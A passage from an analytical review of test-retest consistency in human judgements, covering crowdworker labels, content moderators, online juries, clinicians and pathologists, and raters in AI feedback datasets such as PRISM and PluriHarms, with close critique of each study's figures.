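| **People change their own labels** | Ambiguous or difficult, or poor labelling | Systematic errors, or a shift in society's values |

This would help with AI training. A developer might keep the labels from both sides when people disagree but each person's label stays the same, and rewrite or discard an item that nobody can label consistently.

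The researchers tested the matrix on 50 items from each of four datasets. Annotators judged whether a text was offensive, whether a text was positive, negative or objective ("sentiment"), whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither ("entailment"), and whether an expression referred to anything ("anaphora"; the "it" in "it is raining" does not). Thirty crowdworkers began, and the results come from the 16 who completed both rounds of all four tasks.

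| Task | Within-person agreement | Between-person agreement | Within-person kappa | Between-person kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 74.4% | 68.3% | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Entailment | 72.6% | 58.6% | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Anaphora | 80.5% | 76.2% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% | 0.23 | 0.04 |

If people hold steady views that differ from person to person, annotators should agree with themselves more often than with each other. That gap was 14 points for entailment and only 6 for offence, which doesn't fit the researchers' expectation that offence and sentiment would be the subjective tasks. *Consistency is Key* suggests that the offence and anaphora items were easier than the others. But those two tasks had two possible labels and the others had three, so annotators were more likely to match by chance. On kappa, which corrects for chance,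 anaphora scores lower than both offence and entailment.

Kappa was 0.27 for offence and 0.49 for hate speech, so the offence labels were a good deal less stable once chance is taken into account. The paper also calls its overall figure of 74.2% remarkably similar to the 74.5% from the hate speech experiment, but those percentages don't correct for chance.

Individual crowdworkers differed little in their overall consistency, which ranged from 67.5% to 81.5% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With 200 items each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points. A few careless people therefore cannot explain the instability in this experiment, though the researchers acknowledge that general inattention could explain part of it.

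### Why the test of the matrix failed

The researchers needed an independent way to tell ambiguous items from subjective ones. Two postdoctoral researchers in the field marked each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, then settled their differences with a third. Before that discussion, their agreement (kappa) was 0.26 on the offence items, 0.47 on entailment and 0.02 on anaphora. Their final labels had no detectable relation to the two kinds of agreement (p = 0.26), and *Consistency is Key* reports that the experiment failed to validate the theory.

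The test was too weak to prove the matrix wrong. The two specialists barely agreed on which items were ambiguous, so their labels are a poor standard for judging the matrix. The items' positions in the matrix were also uncertain, since each depends on only 16 people. If every offence item had the same underlying stability, 74.4%, the measured figures would still vary with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The actual standard deviation was 15 points, so chance could account for roughly half of the variance between items.

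The matrix also has a weakness, because its two axes are not independent. If every annotator would call an item offensive on 80% of occasions, the chance that one person gives it the same label twice is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and so is the chance that two different people match. If some people lean more towards "offensive" than others, within-person agreement rises above between-person agreement. Within-person agreement can't be the lower of the two in the long run unless many people change their minds together. The bottom-right box should therefore be almost empty, as *Consistency is Key* predicts, yet 9% of all items and 14% of the offence items landed there. Some of these items may be there because of where the researchers drew the lines between boxes, but others probably landed there by chance.

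A larger experiment could fix the sampling problem, but it would still not distinguish unclear texts from careless labelling. A developer would want to rewrite the texts in the first case and replace the annotators in the second.

### Less disputed posts

*Consistency is Key* selected items that had divided earlier annotators, so its figures do not describe ordinary content. Abercrombie and colleagues did not select for disagreement in the hate speech experiment, but about 41% of their comments were originally labelled "hateful", so that sample is also far from an ordinary comment section.

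A Slovenian project gives a better idea of everyday posts. In *Retweet communities reveal the main sources of hate speech*, Evkoski, Pelicon and colleagues (2021) had ten trained annotators label 60,000 tweets as acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent. Every tweet got two labels, which came from different people for nine in ten tweets and from the same person for the rest.

| Material | Annotators | Within-person agreement | Between-person agreement |
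|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed texts, offensive or not | 16 crowdworkers | 74.4% (0.27) | 68.3% (0.05) |
| Comments, hateful or not | 22 crowdworkers | 74.5% (0.49) | 64.2% (0.29) |
| Slovenian tweets, four classes | 10 trained annotators | 88% (0.79) | 79% (0.60) |

The figures in brackets are kappas in the first two rows and Krippendorff's alpha in the third. Both measures correct for chance agreement, but the version of alpha that Evkoski and colleagues used also treats confusing neighbouring classes as a smaller error than confusing "acceptable" with "violent". The rows are therefore only roughly comparable.

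The Slovenian annotators were clearly more consistent. They had experience from earlier hate speech projects, written guidelines and a trial run, but this training can't explain all of the difference, because most tweets are harmless and easy to label. In the one paper on abusive language in the review, experts under closer supervision were also consistent, with a within-person kappa of 0.89. Short gaps between labels may also have helped, since annotation teams often repeat items in the same session.

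Even so, the trained annotators changed 12% of their labels, while different annotators disagreed on 21%. Annotators thus disagreed with themselves more than half as often as they disagreed with each other, on a large sample not chosen for difficulty.

### What moderation records measure

Moderators decide whether real posts stay up, and their decisions affect the people who wrote them. Most research on moderators' consistency compares different moderators.

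In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 communities on Reddit, a discussion site that relies on volunteer moderators. They found that 13.5% of the decisions belonged to disputed cases, in which at least two moderators had taken opposite actions on the same item. A moderator who removes a comment on Monday and restores it on Tuesday doesn't create a dispute under this definition unless another moderator also acts on it, so the figure leaves out the changes of mind that a retest would detect.

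Many of the disputes involve a bot rather than two people. Bots took 44% of the actions, and they often removed harmless comments because of a single word. In one case, a filter for racist language caught a comment whose writer had jokingly identified as a "europoor", and a human reversed the decision. Alipour and colleagues report that bots took part in 46% of the disputed cases, and that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a human. These figures are hard to reconcile. Disputes among humans alone would make up about 7% of the log under the first figure and about 1% under the second.

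The logs may also understate how often human moderators would disagree, because a dispute can only arise if a second moderator looks at the item. The 24 communities had all chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial.

When one human moderator overruled another, the overruling moderator had been in the job 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues conclude that experienced moderators correct less experienced ones. They may be right, but 51 days is a small difference among moderators whose starting dates are spread over 13 years. The difference could also arise because senior moderators feel freer to overrule others.

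### Audits of moderators

An audit gives the same comments to several moderators, so the results don't depend on which moderator happens to see a comment. In *Venire* (2024), Koshy, Choi and colleagues describe the only two such audits they knew of, both from large Reddit discussion communities. In the first, by Lucas and colleagues, pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of comments, with a kappa of 0.46. In the second, from Koshy's own earlier work, they disagreed on 13% (*Venire*'s introduction gives 16%). Both audits again measure disagreement between people rather than one person's consistency over time.

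Both audits also compared the moderators' answers with what had happened to each comment, and found mismatches of 28% and 26%. This is a little closer to a retest, because time had passed and some moderators may have been judging comments they had dealt with before. But the figures don't separate a moderator's own past decisions from her colleagues'. Some comments may also have stayed up only because no moderator had seen them.

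Koshy and colleagues attribute the inconsistency that users experience to one moderator usually deciding each case, so the outcome depends on who that moderator is. It may also depend on when the moderator decides. A user whose comment is removed while a similar one stays up can't tell which of these explains the difference, and neither could a researcher who had only the audits.

Professional moderators differ from the public as well as from each other. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared their decisions on real comments from a US-based publisher's platform with those of an AI system and 863 registered users. The users would have published about two thirds of the uncivil comments, and their choices were closer to the AI system's than to the professionals'. Users' demographics and activity on the platform did little to explain whether they agreed more with the AI system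 or the professionals. This would happen if many of the users' answers were unstable, but also if the answers reflected stable opinions that the survey didn't measure.

None of these studies had a moderator decide the same case twice, so they don't measure how consistent each moderator is over time. The Slovenian project shows that measuring this need not take much extra work. A platform could put a small share of old cases back into each moderator's queue a few weeks later.

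The crowdworker experiments are a poor substitute for data on moderators, especially on the effects of long shifts. In the hate speech experiment, each round took less than half an hour. Abercrombie and colleagues gave two groups the comments in different orders to stop order effects from biasing the results, but did not report the size of those effects. A moderator who reads abuse all day may become tired, or get used to it and let more through. Detecting such changes would require moderators to label the same posts repeatedly, with the repeats spread across shifts and over months.

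### Reconvening the same jury

Some platforms let groups of users settle disputes. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) tested whether a group would reach the same verdict again by bringing the same online juries back together to judge a second, similar case. They changed the pseudonyms that jurors saw so that people would not realise they had already deliberated together. The experiment measured change within a group and, for comparison, within individuals. But the two cases were not identical, so some jurors may have changed their verdict because of a real difference between them.

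Hu and colleagues found that juries were as consistent as individuals, although they had expected chance remarks early in a discussion to lead the same jury to different decisions. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the experiment had 1,403 participants and 259 trials, and groups repeated their earlier decision about 63% of the time. When the researchers pooled the votes of people who had not talked to each other, the figure was about 46%.

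This seems to conflict with the hate speech experiment, where pooling 22 people's labels made the verdict much more stable than individual labels. Group size may explain part of the difference, since JD Supra's totals work out at about five people per trial, and one changed vote can easily change the verdict of a group that small. The hate speech annotators also saw the same comments again, while the jurors judged new cases.

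Hu and colleagues attribute part of the juries' consistency to polarisation, in which discussion hardens whatever opinion most members held at the start. The consistency therefore doesn't necessarily show that individual jurors' views became steadier. Two juries that began with opposite majorities could each reliably repeat their own verdict, and whether a user's post stayed up would depend on which jury heard the case.

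## Clinicians rating the same case again

Researchers have often asked doctors to judge the same case twice, sometimes years apart. Medicine is also a useful comparison because doctors have long training, often work from written scales, and face some questions that have factual answers, such as whether a mole will spread if left alone. If doctors' answers to such questions also change between occasions, unstable answers don't by themselves show that a question has no correct answer.

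### Could better care have prevented this death?

Medicine's closest equivalent to a harm judgement is probably judging whether better care would have saved a patient. The reviewer has to work out from the record what happened and what would have happened with better care, and decide how good the care should have been.

In 2001, Hayward and Hofer published a study of deaths in seven American veterans' hospitals, with a subtitle saying that preventability is in the eye of the reviewer. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, reanalysed those reviews alongside a British set. Thirteen American physicians had written 383 reviews of 111 deaths, and 22 British ones had written 653 reviews of 191 deaths. The reviewers said how preventable each death was on a five-point scale, from "definitely yes" to "definitely not", and again as a percentage.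 The variation in the five-point answers breaks down like this:

| Source of variation | British deaths | American deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the deaths | 27% | 23% |
| Some reviewers being harsher than others overall | 14% | 17% |
| Everything else | 58% | 60% |

The top row is the reliability of a single review, so only about a quarter of the variation came from differences between the deaths. The middle row is level noise. The bottom row combines occasion noise and stable pattern noise, which can't be separated because no reviewer read the same record twice.

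Careless form-filling doesn't seem to be the main problem. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found that only three of 628 British reviews with answers on both scales called a death "definitely" preventable and then put the chance at 5% or less. The percentage scale was no more reliable than the five-point one, so finer grades didn't help.

Low reliability makes the reviewers look more erratic than they are. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, 13 physicians gave 1,920 ratings, four for each death, and a single review had a reliability of only 0.14. But 80% of the ratings were exactly 0 out of 100, and reliability tends to be low when cases differ so little.

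Noise also inflates the number of deaths that seem preventable. About 9% of the answers in both countries were "definitely" or "probably" preventable. Once Manaseki-Holland and colleagues had adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency, the share of deaths in those categories fell below 1%. The same thing can happen with any rare label. Suppose 20 of 1,000 chatbot requests are harmful and a rater gets 5% of each kind wrong. She will flag 19 of the harmful requests and 49 of the safe ones, for a total of 68, more than three times the true number. But the adjustment takes the typical reviewer's opinion as the target, so if one reviewer spots a fatal mistake that the others overlook, the statistical model treats that insight as noise.

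Averaging several reviews helps. If one review has reliability r, and the errors in different reviews are independent, the average of k reviews has this reliability:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.25, a case needs 12 reviews to reach a reliability of 0.80. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates*, reviewed 23 studies and found kappas between 0.10 and 0.50 for judgements of whether a death was preventable. For a kappa of 0.35, they recommend 8 to 17 reviews of a case before a hospital changes its procedures or punishes anyone. The formula gives a reliability of about 0.81 for 8 reviews and about 0.90 for 17.

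### The same committee, the same records

All of those figures compare different reviewers. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018) had a committee at a Dutch university hospital review 50 of its own cases again. The patients had died between 2013 and 2015, long enough before the study that members were unlikely to remember the cases, and the committee couldn't see its earlier verdicts. For each case, one specialist read the record and presented it, and the committee then decided together.

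In 82% of cases, the committee repeated its verdict on whether care had injured the patient (kappa 0.64). It repeated its verdict on whether the injury was preventable in only 65% (kappa 0.32), and most of the changes were towards leniency. It changed its verdict from preventable to unpreventable for seven of 17 injuries, and from unpreventable to preventable for only one of six.

In 31 cases the same specialist happened to present the record both times, and in the other 19 a different one did:

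| Question | Same specialist | Different specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Did care injure the patient? | 81% (kappa 0.61) | 84% (kappa 0.66) |
| Was the injury preventable? | 10 of 12 (kappa 0.64) | 5 of 11 (kappa 0.03) |

(The paper prints 57% where this table has "10 of 12", but 57% doesn't fit a kappa of 0.64, and the paper's other figures for these cases imply 10 of 12.)

Who presented the case made no difference to judgements of whether care had caused an injury, but it seems to have mattered a great deal to judgements of preventability. We would expect this if each specialist has a fairly steady idea of what counts as preventable and those ideas differ. Klein and colleagues suspect the cause is the lack of a clear definition. With only 23 injuries, however, a gap this large could be due to chance.

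The 65% for preventability combines cases in which the presenter stayed the same with cases in which the presenter changed, so it describes neither group well. The field trials for DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, also mix different sources of disagreement. Their "test-retest" figures come from two different clinicians who interviewed the same patient on separate occasions. If the diagnoses differ, the clinicians may have different standards, or one of them may have been tired. The patient may also have felt better by the second interview, or told the second clinician something new. These figures therefore aren't comparable with the retests of moral dilemmas, in which the same person judged the same case twice.

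### What a written scale changes

Klopotowska, Wierenga and colleagues (2013), in *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, tested several kinds of judgement on the same records. A physician and a pharmacist, working as a team, looked for harm from medication in the records of 25 patients and did so again a year later. A second team, trained in the same method, reviewed 24 of those patients and one other. These are the kappas:

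| Question | Same team, a year later | Different team |
|---|---|---|
| Did medication harm the patient? | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| How certain is it that the drug was the cause? | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Was the harm preventable? | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Was the harm serious? | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Severity was by far the most stable judgement, and the only one on which the two teams agreed closely. The teams graded it with the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events, a US National Cancer Institute scale that has five grades for each kind of event. Klopotowska and colleagues suggest that the scale's explicit grades made the ratings more consistent.

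That is probably part of the explanation, but the teams had written criteria for the other questions too. They judged causation on an adapted World Health Organization scale, and preventability by whether somebody had made a medication error according to national and local guidelines. Severity may be easier to look up. In the full study of 250 patients, 44% of the harms consisted only of abnormal laboratory values, and a potassium reading doesn't change between reviews. The severity kappas also use only two categories, "mild or moderate" and "serious", which leaves fewer ways to disagree. So a written scale seems to help most when its grades refer to something the rater can find in the record, and less when they refer to how certain the rater is, which is still a matter of judgement.

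The teams used a checklist of warning signs, such as particular drugs or abnormal test results. Both teams found nine of the 11 harms linked to a sign on the list, but only 20 of the 33 others. However, the list picked up only 36% of the harms in the full study, so a hospital that relied on it alone would get more consistent results but miss most of the harm.

### Training and discussion

The effect of training is harder to judge, because researchers often measure agreement only afterwards. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, three pharmacists used detailed guidelines to practise on the same patients' records, and met to discuss their differences. They then rated the severity of prescribing errors with kappas of at least 0.76, and a year later they agreed perfectly. Nobody measured their agreement beforehand, so the study can't show how much the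 training contributed. It does suggest that people who learn a common standard can keep to it for a year.

The reviewers of hospital deaths also had training, a day in the United States and a day and a half in Britain, yet the reliability of a single review was only about 0.25. Their trainers had a different aim, which was to make sure that any disagreements were real differences of opinion and not the result of misreading the form or missing part of the record, and they didn't try to get everyone to agree.

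Reviewers can quickly raise their agreement by going back over disputed cases. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, a study from a Canadian hospital, three pairs of reviewers had kappas of 0.14 to 0.33 at first and 0.62 to 0.76 after re-rating. In *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, agreement on 35 records rose from 86% to 100% after the reviewers settled their differences.

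Figures like these are little evidence of whether other reviewers would reach the same verdicts. Hofer and colleagues tested this in 2000 by comparing different pairs of reviewers before and after each pair had discussed a case. The kappa rose only from 0.36 to 0.40, according to Klein and colleagues. In the Dutch medication teams, each physician and pharmacist settled their disagreements by consensus, but the two teams' kappa for whether harm had occurred was still just 0.24. Discussion can evidently lead two people to agree on a verdict that another pair would not reach.

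### Clear and borderline slides

Pathologists offer a cleaner test than record reviewers, since a slide stays the same months later. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) studied biopsies of moles and melanomas in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*. Elmore had a personal reason to be interested, because pathologists had once read her own skin biopsy in three different ways, from benign to invasive melanoma.

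Elmore and colleagues had 118 American pathologists each read a set of 36 or 48 slides twice, at least eight months apart. The slides came in a new order the second time, and nobody told the pathologists that they had seen them before. The researchers then sorted the diagnoses into five classes by how much treatment each required.

| Class at first reading | Same pathologist chose it again | A different pathologist chose it |
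|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 77% | 71% |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | 35% | 25% |
| III: severely abnormal mole, or melanoma that has not invaded | 60% | 45% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 63% | 46% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 83% | 77% |
| All slides | 67% (kappa 0.57) | 55% (kappa 0.42) |

These changes would matter to patients, because class I needs no further treatment, class II may need a narrow excision, and class IV needs at least a centimetre of skin removed on all sides. The full counts imply that pathologists changed their answer about whether a slide showed invasive melanoma 12% of the time. Even so, 86% of the pathologists in the wider study said they were moderately to extremely confident in their assessments of such lesions.

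Breast biopsies show the same pattern. When 49 American pathologists reread 60 of them after nine months or more, they repeated 92% of their diagnoses of invasive cancer and 84% of their diagnoses of ordinary benign tissue, but only 53% of their diagnoses of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer). Different pathologists agreed on atypia 43% of the time. Pathologists examining the lining of the womb also agreed least on the precancerous category, according to the review *Factors associated with interobserver variation amongst pathologists*.

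Part of this contrast arises because a pathologist who changes her mind about a class I slide can only move it up, whereas she can move a class II slide either way. On the second reading, pathologists moved 26% of their class II slides down and 38% up. But class III and IV slides can also move either way, and pathologists repeated those diagnoses far more often than class II diagnoses, so class II seems especially hard to recognise.

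Both sets of slides also contained a much larger share of difficult cases than a pathologist normally sees. In one large American health plan, 83% of biopsies of this kind were class I. After adjusting for this, Elmore and colleagues estimate that a panel of experienced pathologists would confirm about 83% of diagnoses in ordinary practice. In a moderator's queue or a sample of ordinary chatbot traffic, a small share of cases probably also accounts for most of the instability.

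### When there is an outside check

The borderline slides show that judgements can be unstable even when there is a right answer. Whether a mole would have turned into a dangerous cancer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it, but the pathologists disagreed with themselves on 33% of the slides and with each other on 45%, a ratio of about three to four. For the crowdworkers who labelled hateful comments, the figures were about 26% and 36%, nearly the same ratio. Comparing the two kinds of disagreement therefore doesn't tell us whether a question has a factual answer.

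In practice, medicine often lacks an outside check as well. Once a surgeon has removed a mole, nobody can find out how it would have developed. Elmore and colleagues had no biological test for the diagnoses, so they used the consensus of three experienced specialists. On slides that the panel put in class II, only 25% of the other pathologists' readings agreed, while 63% were class I and 13% were higher. Disagreement this lopsided can't be mostly random error. The other pathologists were using a higher threshold for class II than the panel, which a retest alone would not reveal.

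In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, two specialists at a melanoma unit reviewed 121 lesions and disagreed with the original diagnosis in 56% of cases. They changed five diagnoses from a benign mole to melanoma, which could have saved lives. However, they also had the clinical findings and magnified images of the skin, so some of the changes may have come from better information rather than from a second look or greater skill.

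Judgements about whether a death was preventable can't be checked against later events, because nobody can see what would have happened with better care. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues argue that hospitals should ask reviewers how good the care was instead of how likely it is that the death was preventable. They also cite evidence that physicians judge care more harshly when they know the patient did badly. If every reviewer has this bias, their ratings could be stable and agree closely but still be unfair to the doctors involved.

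Some of the clinical findings should also apply to moral judgements of harm, because those findings don't depend on there being a factual answer. Raters will probably be least consistent near the line between two categories, and more consistent when the grades refer to something they can look up, such as whether a reply gives the dose of a drug. The average of 12 reviews is a good estimate of what the typical reviewer thinks, but that opinion can still be wrong. For a diagnosis, researchers can sometimes test it against what happens to patients, and retrain the reviewers if necessary. They have no comparable way to test whether the typical rater is right about how offensive a joke is.

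## Repeated and near-repeated ratings in AI feedback datasets

Developers could retest the people who rate AI replies, as researchers retested the pathologists, but they seldom ask anyone to judge the same reply twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for unplanned repeats and near-repeats.

### What the two datasets record

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) examined how much it matters who gives feedback to AI models. They surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, 1,396 of whom then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often about controversial subjects. Participants scored every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. Up to four models replied to each opening message. The model with the highest score then continued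 the conversation alone, giving two replies to each further message.

The scores measure how good a reply is overall, so a participant could mark one down for being dull or evasive as well as for being harmful. Kirk and colleagues also asked about safety, but only for the best reply to each opening message, so PRISM is a poor source of repeated harm judgements.

*PluriHarms* studies where people disagree about harm. An AI model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. An algorithm then picked 150 of these prompts, mostly from the middle of the range. One hundred Americans each rated all 150 from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top. No prompt appears twice, but some are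 very alike because the algorithm could pick two versions of the same request.

### Finding the inconsistencies

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts, and counted two prompts as similar if the value was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in *PluriHarms*. When the same person had rated both prompts in a similar pair, they called the pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They chose 15 because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person's ratings.

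By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in *PluriHarms* (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Neither figure is a retest result. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. Where the replies differed, the rater may have preferred one to the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, nearly three times the overall rate. The two figures probably come from different sets of pairs. A robustness check in their appendix uses the same similarity threshold but has 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. Based on PRISM's totals, pairing different models' replies to the same opening message would produce about 42,000 pairs, which is close enough to suggest that the check may have used mostly such pairs. Raters are asked to tell good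 replies from bad ones, so giving those replies different scores isn't inconsistent.

### One reply, several scores

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. This left 44 cases, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. They sorted the cases by what they thought had gone wrong:

| Explanation | Cases | Average difference | Example |
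|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (the rater had no opinion) | 25 | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference (formed while answering) | 14 | 33.1 | A suggestion to stop discussing slavery scored 90 and 59 |
| Measurement artefact (confusion or careless reading) | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | 22.0 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

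These cases show that large differences occur, but not how often. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because the scores differed, and don't report how many identical replies received similar scores.

The sorting is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that every inconsistency on generic content, such as greetings and thanks, was a non-attitude, but they had used the type of content, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, to identify non-attitudes. They acknowledge that someone with no opinion and someone with a very unstable one could produce the same scores. The average differences are similar too, so the size of a change doesn't indicate its cause. Of the 44 cases, 18 were generic content and only four involved ethical or political values, so most have little to do with safety.

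The two scores may not always have come from different occasions, although the paper assumes they did. After the opening message, PRISM participants saw two replies from one model side by side. If the model produced the same text twice, a participant would have scored two copies on the same screen, and might have marked one down for being a repeat. This can't fully explain the "Hello" case, which has three scores, because no screen showed more than two replies from one model. But even on different screens, a participant might score the same greeting higher beside three poor replies than beside three better ones. Kirk and colleagues themselves warn that scoring on a scale is harder than choosing between replies, and adds noise to each person's scores.

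### Similar requests, different harm scores

The 673 comparisons in *PluriHarms* come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of these pairs asked for the same thing in different words, or were equally harmless:

| Subject of the two prompts | People | Average scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
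| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| All three | 281 | – | 16.7% |

The Goldman Sachs prompts are a weak test of sensitivity to wording. One asks which degrees senior executives usually have and the other asks where the chief executive studied, and nearly everybody scored both close to zero. On the other two pairs, people's two scores differed by more than 30 points 23% of the time. One person gave 100 to the first reactor prompt and 0 to the second.

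These two pairs seem to show different things. On the reactor pair, the average rating fell by 15 points, so people saw less harm in the second wording. They may have been reacting to the words, or they may have thought the requests were different, since the first prompt asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms and the second asks for a plan to maximise power output. On the app pair, the averages are almost equal, but more than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points, some up and some down. That looks more like instability in individual judgements, though people could also have read the two prompts in opposite ways.

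For the other four pairs, one researcher decided in advance which prompt was more harmful. In 7.9% of comparisons, raters scored the supposedly less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. But some of the predictions are debatable. In one prompt about self-injury, the writer explains that they want to avoid the risks, and the researcher expected this to lower the prompt's score. Raters were judging how much harm an accurate answer would do, and the writer's stated reason might not change that.

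These four pairs also inflate the headline rate. In 106 comparisons, people moved more than 15 points in the predicted direction, which the later analysis treats as correct. The 35.7% counts the same 106 comparisons as inconsistent. Without them, the total falls from 240 to 134, or about 20%. (The main text defines the categories for these pairs differently, but its definitions would produce more than 240 large differences, so this calculation uses the appendix's.)

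Even the 16.7% isn't comparable with the retests of dilemmas or hateful comments. It includes the effect of changes in wording, which a retest would not. It also excludes most day-to-day variation, because participants rated all the prompts in one task that took a median of 65 minutes.

Ghafouri and colleagues ran their own small survey, in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts. They report that the average scores shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and that about 13% of participants, or two people, moved by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the reported spread implies a shift of about 26 points on one pair, which two people could hardly produce.

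### Do inconsistent raters see less harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that less consistent raters gave lower harm scores (a correlation of −0.65), but their measure of consistency involves no repeated judgements. If raters whose judgements change over time also give lower scores, unstable labels would make a dataset more permissive as well as noisier, which would be a serious problem for developers.

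Three AI models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and Ghafouri and colleagues kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated this ratio:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores

They interpret a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences. But the prompts in a theme are different requests, and some may be far more harmful than others. Somebody who carefully separates the mild ones from the serious ones will have a higher ratio than somebody who rates them all 90.

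Raters who score most prompts near 100 can also look consistent because they have little room to differ. Dividing by each rater's own overall variance corrects for people who use a narrow part of the scale throughout, but not for scores that crowd together at one end. Suppose two raters give only scores of 0 and 100, and the prompts in a theme are more harmful than average:

| | Scores of 100 in the theme | Scores of 100 overall | Variance in the theme | Overall variance | Ratio |
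|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 90% | 70% | 900 | 2,100 | 0.43 |
| Lenient rater | 50% | 30% | 2,500 | 2,100 | 1.19 |

Both raters might give the same scores a week later, yet the lenient one appears nearly three times as inconsistent. The example shows that the correlation could appear even if every rater were perfectly stable. It doesn't show how much of the −0.65 arises this way, because real raters used the whole scale. The ratio also depends more on the theme than on the rater. In the paper's statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the unexplained variation in the ratio, and differences between raters for about a tenth.

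Ghafouri and colleagues used the same measure to find that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters at random and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line. They compared draws from all the raters with draws from the half with the lowest ratios. According to their appendix, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). It changed on another 11 when they used only the half with the highest ratios. Together that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both comparisons.

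The paper's abstract also says that filtering shifts the average rating by over 13 points, but that figure is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would shift the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

Many of the prompts are borderline, so some verdicts would flip whichever raters were removed. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report what happens when a random half of the raters is removed, or when the more lenient half is. Without those comparisons, the flips show that the choice of raters matters, but not that unstable raters are responsible.

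### Inattention and richer models of noise

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that the large differences arose because people weren't paying attention. They report that the inconsistencies persist among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on unambiguous items, and that the inconsistencies vary with the wording and the type of content.

Passing the attention checks is weak evidence that a rater was careful throughout. *PluriHarms* used three checks and excluded eight of 108 people for failing at least one. A rater whose mind wanders on 5% of prompts would pass all three 86% of the time, but about 10% of their pairs of ratings would include a careless score.

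The Goldman Sachs pair is more convincing. Careless scoring should affect it too, but only 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, compared with 22% and 24% on the two technical pairs. Inattention probably explains some of the large differences but not most of them, unless people are more likely to skim technical prompts.

Another objection is that developers can already deal with inconsistency by extending the Bradley-Terry model to allow for less reliable raters and more difficult items. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge these extensions but reply that a single noise term would not distinguish scores from people with no opinion, which contain no information about values, from scores that depend on the wording, which contain some. This is a fair point in principle, but it helps in practice only if developers can tell the two kinds of score apart, and the researchers relied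 on their own interpretation to sort the PRISM cases.

They add that standard noise models work poorly when errors lean towards leniency. This part of the reply depends on the doubtful inconsistency ratio. Even if the lean is real, a model with a separate strictness setting for each rater could account for much of it.

### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, ask what happens if many raters' judgements shift in the same direction because they work under the same stressful conditions. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. This would be a form of occasion noise that averaging scores across these raters wouldn't remove.

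Their argument uses a simple formula. Let p₀ be the usual chance that a rater prefers the more comforting of two replies, f the share of labels from strained raters, and δ the amount by which strain raises that chance. The chance across the whole dataset is then:

p = p₀ + f × δ

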